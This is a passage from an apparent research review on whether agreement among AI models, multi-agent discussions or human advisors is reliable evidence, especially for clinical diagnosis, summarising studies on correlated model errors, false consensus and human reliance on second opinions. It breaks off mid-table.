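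Models can also share an origin, because developers often build a new model by adapting an existing one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model that reads images with a text-only Llama model. On questions that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as expected for closely related models. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting those two, so someone going by company names would have counted them as separate opinions.

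Image classifiers can learn errors from their labels, which developers often take from radiologists' reports. If the radiologists overlooked small fractures, classifiers of quite different designs may all learn to overlook them. A test with labels from the same source would count the shared mistake as correct.

Even models that have nothing else in common can all be wrong if information about the patient is missing or misleading. If nobody recorded that a patient had stopped taking her heart tablets, every model will work from the same incomplete notes. Somebody has to ask the patient, because a hospital can't fix the notes by choosing different models.

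Repeated runs of one model also share its mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling* explains that as the number of runs grows, a vote among them settles on the model's most common answer to each question, whether or not it is right. However, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among runs of one model can be a better sign that its answer is right than agreement within a mixed panel, even though the mixed panel is more accurate. Ten matching runs are therefore best treated as a single opinion, with their agreement indicating how much confidence to place in it.

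### How often models make the same mistake

On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree. With more options, they agree only if they choose the same wrong one. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens in two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 33%. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

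Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are so plausible that two unrelated people would choose them too. This matters when explaining why the models agree, but whatever the reason, a clinician who relies on their agreement sees the same wrong answer from both.

More accurate models had a larger proportion of their wrong answers in common, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for who made each model. This may be because better models fail mainly on questions with a very plausible wrong option. If the pattern has continued since 2025, today's models make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

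Buying models from different companies seems to help only a little. In Kim and colleagues' data, the rate of matching wrong answers was higher for models from the same company, by about 2 percentage points in the first set of questions and 7 in the other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested language models as judges of other models' answers, found that judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same one.

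Unanimity can be misleading on medical questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that eight candidate answers all agreed in the first round on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical sets, and that 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Eight independent models that were each right just 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions would be wrong in only about 4% of their unanimous answers. On a set of much harder questions, the eight answers agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

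One way to test a unanimous answer is to ask again after supplying evidence against it. In *Unanimously Wrong*, 14% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers changed under this test, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning. But at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change, so an unchanged answer could still easily be wrong.

Shared errors also limit what developers gain by combining models' answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a majority vote of twelve models got 88.0% of medical questions right, while the best single model got 88.3% right at about a tenth of the cost. The best committee of four models beat the best single model by 1.1 points. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026) found a similar gain on other medical questions, where a vote of three models scored 78.9% and the best single model scored 77.7%. These results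 are partly explained by weaker models, which can outvote a strong model that is right.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a starker example from outside medicine. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, well below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if a question has four options, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random will also be right about 99% of the time. Showing every model's answer therefore does little to help a reader who can't recognise the right one.

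### Agreement on choices that have no right answer

Some clinical decisions depend on what matters most to the patient. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options that favoured different values. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which may prevent harm but overrides the patient's wishes. Twelve language models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

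Pairs of models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of cases, pairs of physicians in 38% to 82%, and pairs of one model and one physician in 28% to 76%. Pairs choosing between two options by coin toss would agree in about half. The ranges for models and physicians aren't strictly comparable, because 25 physicians form 300 pairs and 12 models only 66, and a larger number of pairs tends to include more extreme ones. Still, the models seem to have agreed more than the physicians did.

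When several models recommend an involuntary hold, no later test can show that they were wrong, as one could if they had all misdiagnosed pneumonia. Applying Bayes' rule to their agreement requires knowing how often models agree when they are right and how often they agree when they are wrong, and neither frequency exists here. Their agreement shows only that they resolve the conflict between the patient's liberty and safety in the same way, perhaps because their developers trained them similarly.

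Agreement between models doesn't show that they have the same priorities, because two models, like two doctors, can choose the same option for different reasons. Chandak and colleagues used each model's choices across all 50 cases to estimate how much weight it gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm and fairness. These estimates varied about as much among models as among physicians.

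A model's consistency across repeated runs also did not show that a choice was easy. The typical model gave the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs on 82% of the cases, but in 24 of the 50 cases neither option had the support of more than 70% of physicians. The models' recommendations varied no more on the cases that divided physicians than on the others, so a doctor who saw ten identical recommendations could not tell from them that her colleagues were split.

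Many decisions depend on both facts and values. Pozzi and colleagues imagined a patient who had a small blood clot and was afraid of bleeding again. If ten models agreed on the risk of bleeding, their agreement could be evidence about that risk, though they might share the same errors. If they agreed that the patient should take blood thinners, that would not be evidence of how much the patient should fear a bleed. A display that reported only "ten of ten recommend treatment" would not separate the estimate of the risk from the judgment about how much a bleed matters.

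### When the models talk to each other first

When several agents discuss a case before answering, each reads what the others have written, so their final agreement may come more from the conversation than from the patient's data.

Suppose the first agent is right 90% of the time, which gives odds of 9 to 1. If a second agent examined the data afresh with the same accuracy and independent errors, its agreement would raise the odds to 81 to 1. But if the second agent mostly repeats what it has read, it might agree 98% of the time when the first agent is right and 90% when it is wrong. Its agreement would then multiply the odds by only 98 ÷ 90, raising the chance that the first agent is right from 90% to 90.7%. Its disagreement would be much more informative, cutting that chance to 64%, because it is five times as likely when the first agent is wrong (10% versus 2%).

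In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how often agents merely repeat themselves. They read transcripts of agents' discussions and listed ten ways these go wrong. They then used an AI auditor to look for these failures in 14,400 runs covering six multi-agent systems and six sets of medical questions, some with images. The auditor followed each discussion without interfering.

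In 98.4% of the runs, agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 28.8%, the final answer relied on an agent's role, such as "radiologist", instead of a check of the facts. In 16.6%, an agent reported a finding that the text or image didn't support. In 5.1%, a wrong majority overrode a correct minority view.

In one discussion of a pathology image, an agent chose the right answer but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the group unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. In another discussion, three specialist agents reached the same answer by applying incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that summarised the discussion treated the conflict as a difference in terminology. A clinician who saw only the final count would have thought the three opinions supported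 one another.

The 98.4% figure is a poor measure of harm, because an agent that repeats a correct view does no damage. The 5.1% figure is a closer measure. The percentages are also rough, since medical experts checked 200 of the auditor's positive findings and rejected 48 of them. Zhu and colleagues counted failures in the discussion, so these figures don't show how many extra wrong answers the discussions caused. A separate comparison with single models gave mixed results, and discussion often lowered accuracy where the single model was already strong.

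Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, studied a related problem they call silent agreement, in which agents settle on an answer without real discussion or criticism. They tested two systems, MedAgents and MDAgents, on especially hard questions from two medical question sets.

| System and question set | All answers reached by silent agreement | Wrong answers reached by silent agreement |
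|---|---|---|
| MedAgents, MedQA | 64.0% | 61.9% |
| MDAgents, MedQA | 61.0% | 68.1% |
| MedAgents, PubMedQA | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| MDAgents, PubMedQA | 61.0% | 64.0% |

Silent agreement was nearly as common among all answers as among wrong ones, so the last column doesn't show that it is the main cause of error. The two columns would be close anyway on questions this hard, because wrong answers make up so much of the total. In a more informative statistical test, Wang and colleagues found that silent agreement and errors occurred together more often than expected by chance in both systems. But a misleading question could cause both by leading every agent to the same wrong answer, which would leave them nothing to discuss.

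To reduce silent agreement, Wang and colleagues added a "catfish agent" that challenges the emerging answer, more forcefully when the other agents agree too quickly. With it, silent agreement fell to 17% on MedQA and 11% on PubMedQA. Across nine sets of hard medical questions, the system's average accuracy was 12.7 points above that of DeepSeek-R1, the best earlier model. But DeepSeek-R1 worked alone, and the catfish system ran on a different model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dissent.

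Theorists have reached different conclusions about whether discussion should help. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats agents as updating their beliefs after reading each other's answers and proves that, under certain conditions, their average belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. Most of the benefit of a group would then come from the final vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this with a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a vote if some answer in the group fits the truth well enough to draw the others towards it. The two results are compatible because the first assumes that the agents are essentially alike. Discussion can help more when one agent contributes something that the others lack.

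A small test of treatment advice fits the pessimistic result. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent playing a general practitioner with a simulated team of specialists on four patient cases with conflicting conditions. The single agent did as well as the team. Wu and colleagues capped the team's discussions at five rounds because the agents tended to repeat themselves after that.

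### Panels whose errors differ

The case for consulting several models is strongest when they fail on different patients. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of three "doctor" agents under a supervising agent. Some teams used three copies of one model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and one team used a model from each company. Every agent had the same instructions, so the teams differed mainly in their models.

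On nearly 500 rare-disease cases, the mixed team ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.3%, compared with 37.6% for the best single model and 36.6% for the best team of copies. It included the right diagnosis in its top ten in 61.4%, compared with 56.4% for the best single model and 57.1% for the best team of copies. The gain in the top ten may be larger because a model with different strengths can add the right disease to the list even if the other models don't rank it first.

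The teams of copies sometimes did worse than one copy alone. On one set of 88 cases, a single copy of Google's model ranked the right diagnosis first in 47.7% of cases, while a team of three copies did so in 43.2%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the copies reinforced each other's mistakes or that discussion led them to drop a correct first answer.

Mixing companies helped less on a second collection, which had 165 complex published cases. The mixed team's first choice was right in 36.4% of them, compared with 35.8% for three copies of OpenAI's model, a difference of one case. In three of the four sets of cases, the mixed team also missed 7% to 14% that the best single model or best team of copies had diagnosed correctly. In some of these, two models with the same wrong answer outvoted a correct diagnosis. The mixed team gained more cases than it lost, but a doctor shown only the merged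 answer would not have seen those losses.

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains with councils of four different models. On 100 invented eye cases, each model first answered independently. The models then ranked all four answers without knowing which model had written which, and one of them combined everything into a final answer. Because they first answered separately, the models could not copy one another before the ranking.

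| Council | Right diagnosis: members' average | Right diagnosis: council | Potentially harmful answers: members' average | Potentially harmful answers: council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship commercial models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast commercial models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open-source models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

These comparisons somewhat overstate the councils' advantage because they use the average member as the baseline. A hospital that could identify the best member in advance would gain less by adding the other three. A language model also graded the answers, although it was not a member of any council. The drop in potentially harmful answers is more impressive. Many of those harms come from omissions, such as not recommending an urgent test, and four models are less likely to all miss the same thing than one model is to miss it alone.

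Even a team made from one model can improve on its first attempt. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had each of eight models play several specialists on difficult published cases. A language model calibrated against physicians' ratings scored the team's final report above the first specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The researchers acknowledge that such gains may come from making more attempts rather than from exchanging views. The model with the best reports also reached agreement in the fewest rounds, so quick agreement isn't always a bad sign.

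People are less likely than another language model to repeat a language model's errors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. The physicians and models answered without seeing one another's answers. A formula merged the lists, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top and to sources that had been more accurate on other cases.

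The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians, but adding a single physician still improved the result. Depending on the model, its list of five diagnoses left out the right one in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician named the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place, and groups of five physicians named it in 55% to 65%. The models also named the right diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases where a physician had missed it.

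Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to differences between physicians' errors and models' errors. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did when both were wrong. Agreement between a physician and a model is therefore better evidence that a diagnosis is right than agreement between two models of similar accuracy.

The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024, and today's stronger models may leave less for physicians to add. The cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may have left out the most routine and the most difficult patients. The study also tested a formula, not a doctor who reads the models' answers before deciding. Once she has seen them, her diagnosis is no longer independent. The models' answers also stop being independent if she first tells them what she suspects, because they may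 repeat it.

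## Does an additional AI opinion help people judge when to rely on advice?

A person who sees two AI answers has to work out what their agreement or disagreement means. Most experiments on this used lay participants and non-medical tasks, such as judging film reviews or answering trivia questions. These participants had little knowledge to check the advice against and little to lose by being wrong. In the MIT study of skin disease, doctors were much better than lay people at catching an AI's errors, so percentages from lay experiments are a poor guide to how often an AI would mislead clinicians. The experiments can still test whether a second opinion helps people who are unsure of the answer, who are also the people who most want one.

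A second opinion might lower people's trust in an AI, help them understand what its outputs contain, or help them tell right advice from wrong. Lower trust doesn't guarantee that people will judge advice better. Neither does better understanding, because people who fully understand two contradictory answers may still not know which is right.

### A second opinion on every case

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, describe three experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They preregistered all three, recording their measures and planned analyses beforehand. Each participant judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative while seeing an AI's verdict, which was right on 15 of them. The reviewer's star rating determined the correct answer.

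Participants didn't judge the reviews alone first, so the experiments can't measure relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. Lu and colleagues counted every answer that matched a wrong AI verdict as over-reliance and every answer that differed from a correct one as under-reliance, even if the participant would have given the same answer without advice. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair.

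In the first experiment, with 428 participants, a control group saw only the AI's verdict. Three other groups also saw another worker's verdict on every review. Lu and colleagues took these second opinions from an earlier pilot and sorted the workers into those who agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

The second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups, and both effects were largest with the workers who agreed least with the AI. Accuracy did not change significantly. With the workers who agreed most, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. The AI was wrong on five reviews and right on 15, so the average participant avoided about 0.6 mistakes and made about 0.9 new ones.

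If people always reacted this way, a second opinion would improve accuracy only when the first AI was right less than about 66% of the time. If the first AI were right 90% of the time, a second opinion would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. Lu and colleagues note more generally that the more accurate the first AI is, the more likely a second opinion is to do harm.

Participants relied on the AI less without getting much better at telling when it was wrong. When one of the mostly agreeing workers contradicted the AI, the odds that a participant followed it fell by about 70% if the AI was right and 68% if it was wrong. Agreement didn't make participants follow the AI more than the control group did. The clearest benefit was that participants who saw the least agreeing workers' opinions were more confident in their correct answers than the control group, with no clear change in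 their confidence in wrong ones.

Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the level of agreement as a shortcut for estimating how accurate the AI was overall, which saved them the effort of judging each review. Mishra and colleagues similarly interpret the result to mean that people treat disagreement as a general cue about trust and not as evidence about the specific case. They add that disagreement tends to come with worse advice in studies like this one, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the disagreement or to the worse advice.

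The published agreement rates make it possible to work out how much attention the second opinions deserved.

| | Workers who mostly agreed with the AI | Workers who seldom agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinions that were right | 72% | 42% |
| AI right when the two agreed | 80% | 78% |
| AI right when the two disagreed | 57% | 74% |

When workers who mostly agreed with the AI disagreed with it, the AI was more likely than usual to be wrong, although it was still more likely to be right than they were. Disagreement from workers who seldom agreed with the AI was almost no evidence of an error, because the AI was right on 75% of reviews anyway. Yet their disagreement cut participants' odds of following the AI by 61% when it was right and by 75% when it was wrong. The larger drop for wrong advice is an improvement, but participants also rejected much correct advice.

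They could not have known this, because nobody told them how accurate the other workers were. The experiment was therefore a harsh test of second opinions. A more accurate second advisor that made mistakes on different reviews might have helped.

The participants also worked fast. The median time for the whole experiment was 176 seconds, and the 20 reviews total almost 6,000 words, so hardly anyone can have read them properly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people who label data for a living often work the same way. Someone who hasn't read the review has little to go on except the two verdicts. A doctor who has examined the patient has more to go on, though one clicking through results at the end of a shift may not.

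### A person or another AI?

The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the source of the second opinion matters. Lu and colleagues reused verdicts from the workers who agreed with the AI most and least. They told some participants that the verdicts came from another worker and told others that they came from a second AI trained with a different algorithm.

All four groups that saw second opinions relied less on the first AI than the control group did, and all four rejected more of its correct advice. Over-reliance fell significantly in three of them. Accuracy didn't improve in any group, and it fell significantly in the group that saw mostly agreeing verdicts labelled as an AI's and the group that saw mostly disagreeing verdicts labelled as a person's. The label had no significant effect on any of the four measures of reliance. Similarly, in Gaube and colleagues' experiment,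 labelling the advice as an AI's or a radiologist's made no significant difference to doctors' diagnoses.

However, the verdicts labelled as an AI's still came from the workers, so the experiment shows that the label made little difference but doesn't show that a second AI is as useful as a second person. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a real second model would probably share more of the first model's mistakes than the workers did. It would then agree with more of the wrong advice and give people less reason to question it.

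### Opinions on request

Lu and colleagues noticed that second opinions did harm mainly by contradicting the AI when it was right. If people could tell roughly when the AI was wrong, they might do better by asking for a second opinion only then. In the third experiment, the 336 participants saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button.

Only about a third of the people who had a button to request a second opinion ever used it. They were 31 people in the group whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI and 44 in the group whose second opinions seldom did. The 31 requested a second opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. The 44 did so on 43% and 37%, respectively. These differences could be due to chance, so people were at best slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong.

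People who could press a button for a second opinion rejected correct advice more often than the control group did, but over-reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On this evidence, offering second opinions on request was no better than showing them every time.

A further analysis of the people who used the button gave a more hopeful result. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a person in the control group on characteristics such as age, education, programming knowledge and a short test of reflective thinking. Among the 31 whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among their matches, and under-reliance was about 20% in both groups. Accuracy was 73% compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 whose second opinions seldom agreed with the AI, over-reliance was also lower than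 among their matches, but under-reliance was higher.

Lu and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the better result. People may ask for a second opinion more often when the AI is wrong, and a second advisor who mostly agrees with the AI will seldom talk them out of correct advice. How often people asked differed little between correct and incorrect AI advice, so the first reason can't explain much. The quality of the second opinions explains more, because workers who mostly agreed with the AI contradicted it on 40% of the reviews it got wrong and only 18% of those it got right.

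Matching is weaker evidence than random assignment because it can balance only the characteristics that researchers measure, while random assignment also balances, on average, the ones they don't. If the people who clicked the button were more careful readers, they would have caught more of the AI's mistakes even without a second opinion, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to the button. The control group must have included careful readers too, but it had no button, so nobody can tell which of its members would have clicked. A stronger design would randomize whether the second opinion is shown each time someone asks for it.

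Another reason for doubt is that in the group whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, under-reliance rose overall but apparently not among the people who asked for one. If both findings are right, the increase came mostly from people who never saw a second opinion. Perhaps seeing the button for requesting one made people think the AI needed checking, or perhaps the 31 matched controls were unusual.

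Optional advice also helps only those who seek it. In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts for running a city. When a second AI's forecast required an extra step, some participants never tried to get it and others tried but failed. When participants saw forecasts from two AIs, they gave some weight to each and about a third of the weight to their own first estimate. Averaging like this can work well with numbers, because a forecast that is too high partly cancels one that is too low. A doctor can average two estimates of the chance of pneumonia this way, but can't average two different diagnoses, such as pneumonia and heart failure.

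### Several answers from one model

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when a language model contradicts itself. The researchers asked 252 British and American participants which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the topic and rated how capable the AI was.

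Participants gave lower ratings when the passages contradicted each other, so they trusted the AI less. The evidence that contradictory passages also improved their comprehension is weaker. Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed, and were higher with contradictory passages only after statistical adjustment. When Lee and colleagues analysed the groups separately, the improvement appeared among participants shown two passages but not among those shown three.

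The adjusted result is hard to interpret because a set of passages was contradictory exactly when it mixed right and wrong ones, and the analysis adjusted for the share of right passages. It therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of how much correct information people saw. One of the three questions also asked for the country itself, which tests whether people chose the right answer as much as whether they understood the text. Still, some participants reported reading more closely, including one who wrote that "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information".

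The study also roughly tests whether people can judge when to rely on advice. Lee and colleagues recorded how many participants who first gave a different answer switched to the one most of their passages supported.

| | All passages gave the same answer | Three passages split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong at first, most passages right: switched | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
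| Participant right at first, most passages wrong: switched | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Contradiction made participants about 25 percentage points less likely to switch, whether the majority was right or wrong. The numbers are small and come from a single question, but the pattern matches that of the film reviews. Of the 16 people who knew the right answer and saw one of the three passages confirm it, 11 still gave it up. One participant said they felt confident because two of the three passages mentioned Germany.

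Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer from models that are right more than 90% of the time and two answers from less accurate ones. In their simulations, three passages lowered comprehension at nearly every level of accuracy, perhaps because people skimmed them or went with the majority. Larger panels, such as those in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), can also pressure people to conform.

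*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested the effect of showing people up to ten answers at once. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, saw one answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers to the same question, one set with similar passages highlighted. The number of answers had no significant effect on questionnaire ratings of trust, workload or how human the model seemed. A study this small could easily miss an effect, but the interviews suggest another explanation, that people reacted in opposite ways. One participant took conflicting answers to mean that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another thought that varied answers showed how much it knew.

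When the answers agreed, some participants took this as proof. One said that after seeing the same main answer every time, "I wouldn't even check Google". A logic puzzle from the same study shows why this is risky. It asked which of three women had an elder brother. Keira was the oldest child in her family, so she couldn't have one, yet eight of the ten answers printed in the paper begin by naming her. Someone who went with the most common answer would get the puzzle wrong, but could avoid the mistake by checking just one of the answers against the facts.

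### Contradictions and sources within one answer

An answer can also contradict itself, which gives the reader something definite to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers each. A fictional AI called Theta answered all eight, four of them correctly. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

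The explanations came from a real language model, and three of the 12 that supported wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. With no explanation, they accepted about 73% of wrong answers. A contradictory explanation was therefore about as persuasive as no explanation.

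This looks like better discrimination, because people relied less on answers that were wrong. But none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would have reduced reliance on those answers just as much. The researchers also didn't assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in explanations for three particular questions, and people may have found those wrong answers easier to doubt anyway.

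The evidence on sources is stronger because the researchers assigned them at random. When an answer had no explanation, adding three links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Participants' overall accuracy rose from about 45% to 53%. This suggests that sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas second opinions on film reviews made people follow both right and wrong advice less often.

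A likely reason is that a source gives people evidence to check, while a second opinion gives them only another answer. When the AI was wrong, participants who clicked on a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful, a problem that also affects the comparison between people who did and didn't ask for a second opinion. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked.

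The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Less reliable sources might not help. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, citations that seemed to support a wrong answer misled many of the physicians.

### Do people pick the answer they already favoured?

Confirmation bias may lead someone who sees several answers to choose the one that matches what they already thought. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people diagnosing themselves with AI, notes that advice agreeing with a user's first guess can make them more confident even when other explanations remain plausible. A few participants in the experiments that showed several answers reasoned this way. One of Lee and colleagues' participants saw two conflicting passages and took the one that matched their earlier answer as a sign that it could be correct. One of Swoopes and colleagues' participants trusted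 multiple answers more because "I can always find some information that I really approve of".

A study of how people choose among AI advisors at first seems to suggest the opposite. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 British and American participants eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. A questionnaire about personal values had indicated which option each participant should favour. Three AI advisors then replied. One recommended that option for reasons that fitted the participant's values, another recommended it for reasons that didn't, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite choice. For someone who valued friendship over achievement, the third advisor might argue for staying home because caring for a friend also means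 not wearing yourself out.

When asked which advisor they would want to consult, participants chose the one that did not share their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both their decision and their reasons 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The two advisors that agreed with their decision therefore received 60% of the choices, slightly less than the 67% expected if people had chosen at random.

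But the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do. A person can value friendship above achievement and still intend to stay home and prepare. Anyone who privately preferred the opposite option had only one advisor who recommended it. If participants preferred the opposite option in 40% of cases, people who only wanted confirmation would have produced the same result. The study therefore can't rule out that participants picked the answer they already favoured.

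The preference for the dissenting advisor also disappeared when participants chose advisors for new tasks without first seeing their recommendations. The advisor that had shared both participants' decision and their reasons gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the dissenter. Perhaps people enjoy reading a good argument for the other side when they can reject it, but are less keen to rely on an advisor that may decide against them.

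Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so Park and colleagues couldn't measure whether anyone chose better advice. A medical version of the experiment could measure this by recording a doctor's diagnosis before showing her several model outputs, then counting how often she chose the output that matched a wrong diagnosis. It could also test whether she takes a dissenting diagnosis more seriously when the argument for it starts from a finding she already considers important.

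## Does visible agreement lead people to accept wrong advice?

A person who sees several different answers can choose among them, but if every model gives the same answer, she has to accept it or reject it without support from any model. Rejecting it may feel harder than rejecting one model's advice, and this does harm if it makes her give up correct answers. The experiments that measured this effect again used lay participants and non-medical tasks.

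### Two ways a majority can persuade

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people a visual question with an obvious answer, after they had heard the rest of their group, who were secretly working with him, all give the same wrong one. Participants went along with the group in 37% of trials on average, as Tsuchiya and Baba recount in *More Isn't Always Better*. The effect was strongest with a majority of three, and it weakened when even one other person sided with the participant.

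Psychologists distinguish two reasons people go along with a majority. They may take its agreement as evidence, reasoning that so many others are unlikely to be wrong, or they may feel pressure to conform because standing alone is uncomfortable, even if they still doubt the majority's answer. Learning how weak the evidence from agreement can be might make people more careful if they go along for the first reason, but it won't help those who already doubt the majority and go along anyway. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, for example, estimates that ten AI judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

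An experiment with chatbots fits the first reason better. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 British and American participants stated an opinion and then discussed it over four rounds with three AI agents in a group chat. For some participants, all three agents argued against them throughout. For others, one agent argued against them and two supported them. In a third version, the agents that had supported the participant switched sides one after the other.

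On factual questions, three opposing agents changed people's opinions fastest and most. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the three versions made little difference. This pattern is consistent with people treating a majority as evidence, since a majority can't show that a preference is mistaken. But three agents also supply more arguments than one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of what they wrote.

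In the version where agents changed sides, participants had gained more confidence on factual questions by the end than those who faced a single opponent. Lee and Lee suggest in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when there is no new information. A clinician who watches software agents discuss a case and come to agree could have the same experience.

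People sometimes conform on moral questions too. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 participants 18 moral dilemmas. A control group answered alone. Others either joined a video call with six people working with the researchers, four of whom answered first, or heard a recorded AI answer first. The AI gave either its choice alone or its choice with a sentence or two of reasoning. Most of the answers participants heard went against common moral views. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 with the group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. A single AI that gave brief reasons was thus nearly as persuasive as a group of people, so a panel of models may owe some of its influence to its explanations rather than its size.

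### Panels of one, three and five models

Tsuchiya and Baba tested AI panels directly, with 348 participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. In the main study, they randomly assigned 260 participants to one of three prediction tasks and to a panel of one, three or five AI advisors. Participants used short profiles to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 in the mid-1990s, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases, answering once alone and again after seeing the advice.

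The advisors were decision trees, simple models that make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), but often on different ones. A language model turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Participants saw the advisors one at a time and had to identify which features each had used, so they can't have skipped the advice as easily as the people who rushed through the film reviews.

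Participants were right about 64% of the time before seeing any advice. On the income task, average accuracy after advice was 70.6% with one advisor and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one advisor and 68% with three. Both differences were statistically significant but small, at one or two more correct answers in 50. The number of advisors made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

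These results are modest, since anyone who copied a single advisor would have scored 70%. The typical participant in the dating task scored below that even with three advisors. Measures of reliance also barely differed between panel sizes, so people with three advisors may have done better because a majority of three trees is right more often than one tree, not because they judged the advice more carefully.

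The evidence is too weak to conclude that five advisors are worse than three. Each group had only 26 to 32 people, and the advantage of five over one in the dating task came close to significance (p = 0.064).

### What unanimity did

The trees sometimes all agreed and sometimes split, so Tsuchiya and Baba could compare how people responded in each case. The table shows what participants with three advisors did when their first answer differed from the majority's. Each figure is the average of the participants' individual rates.

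| Three advisors | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
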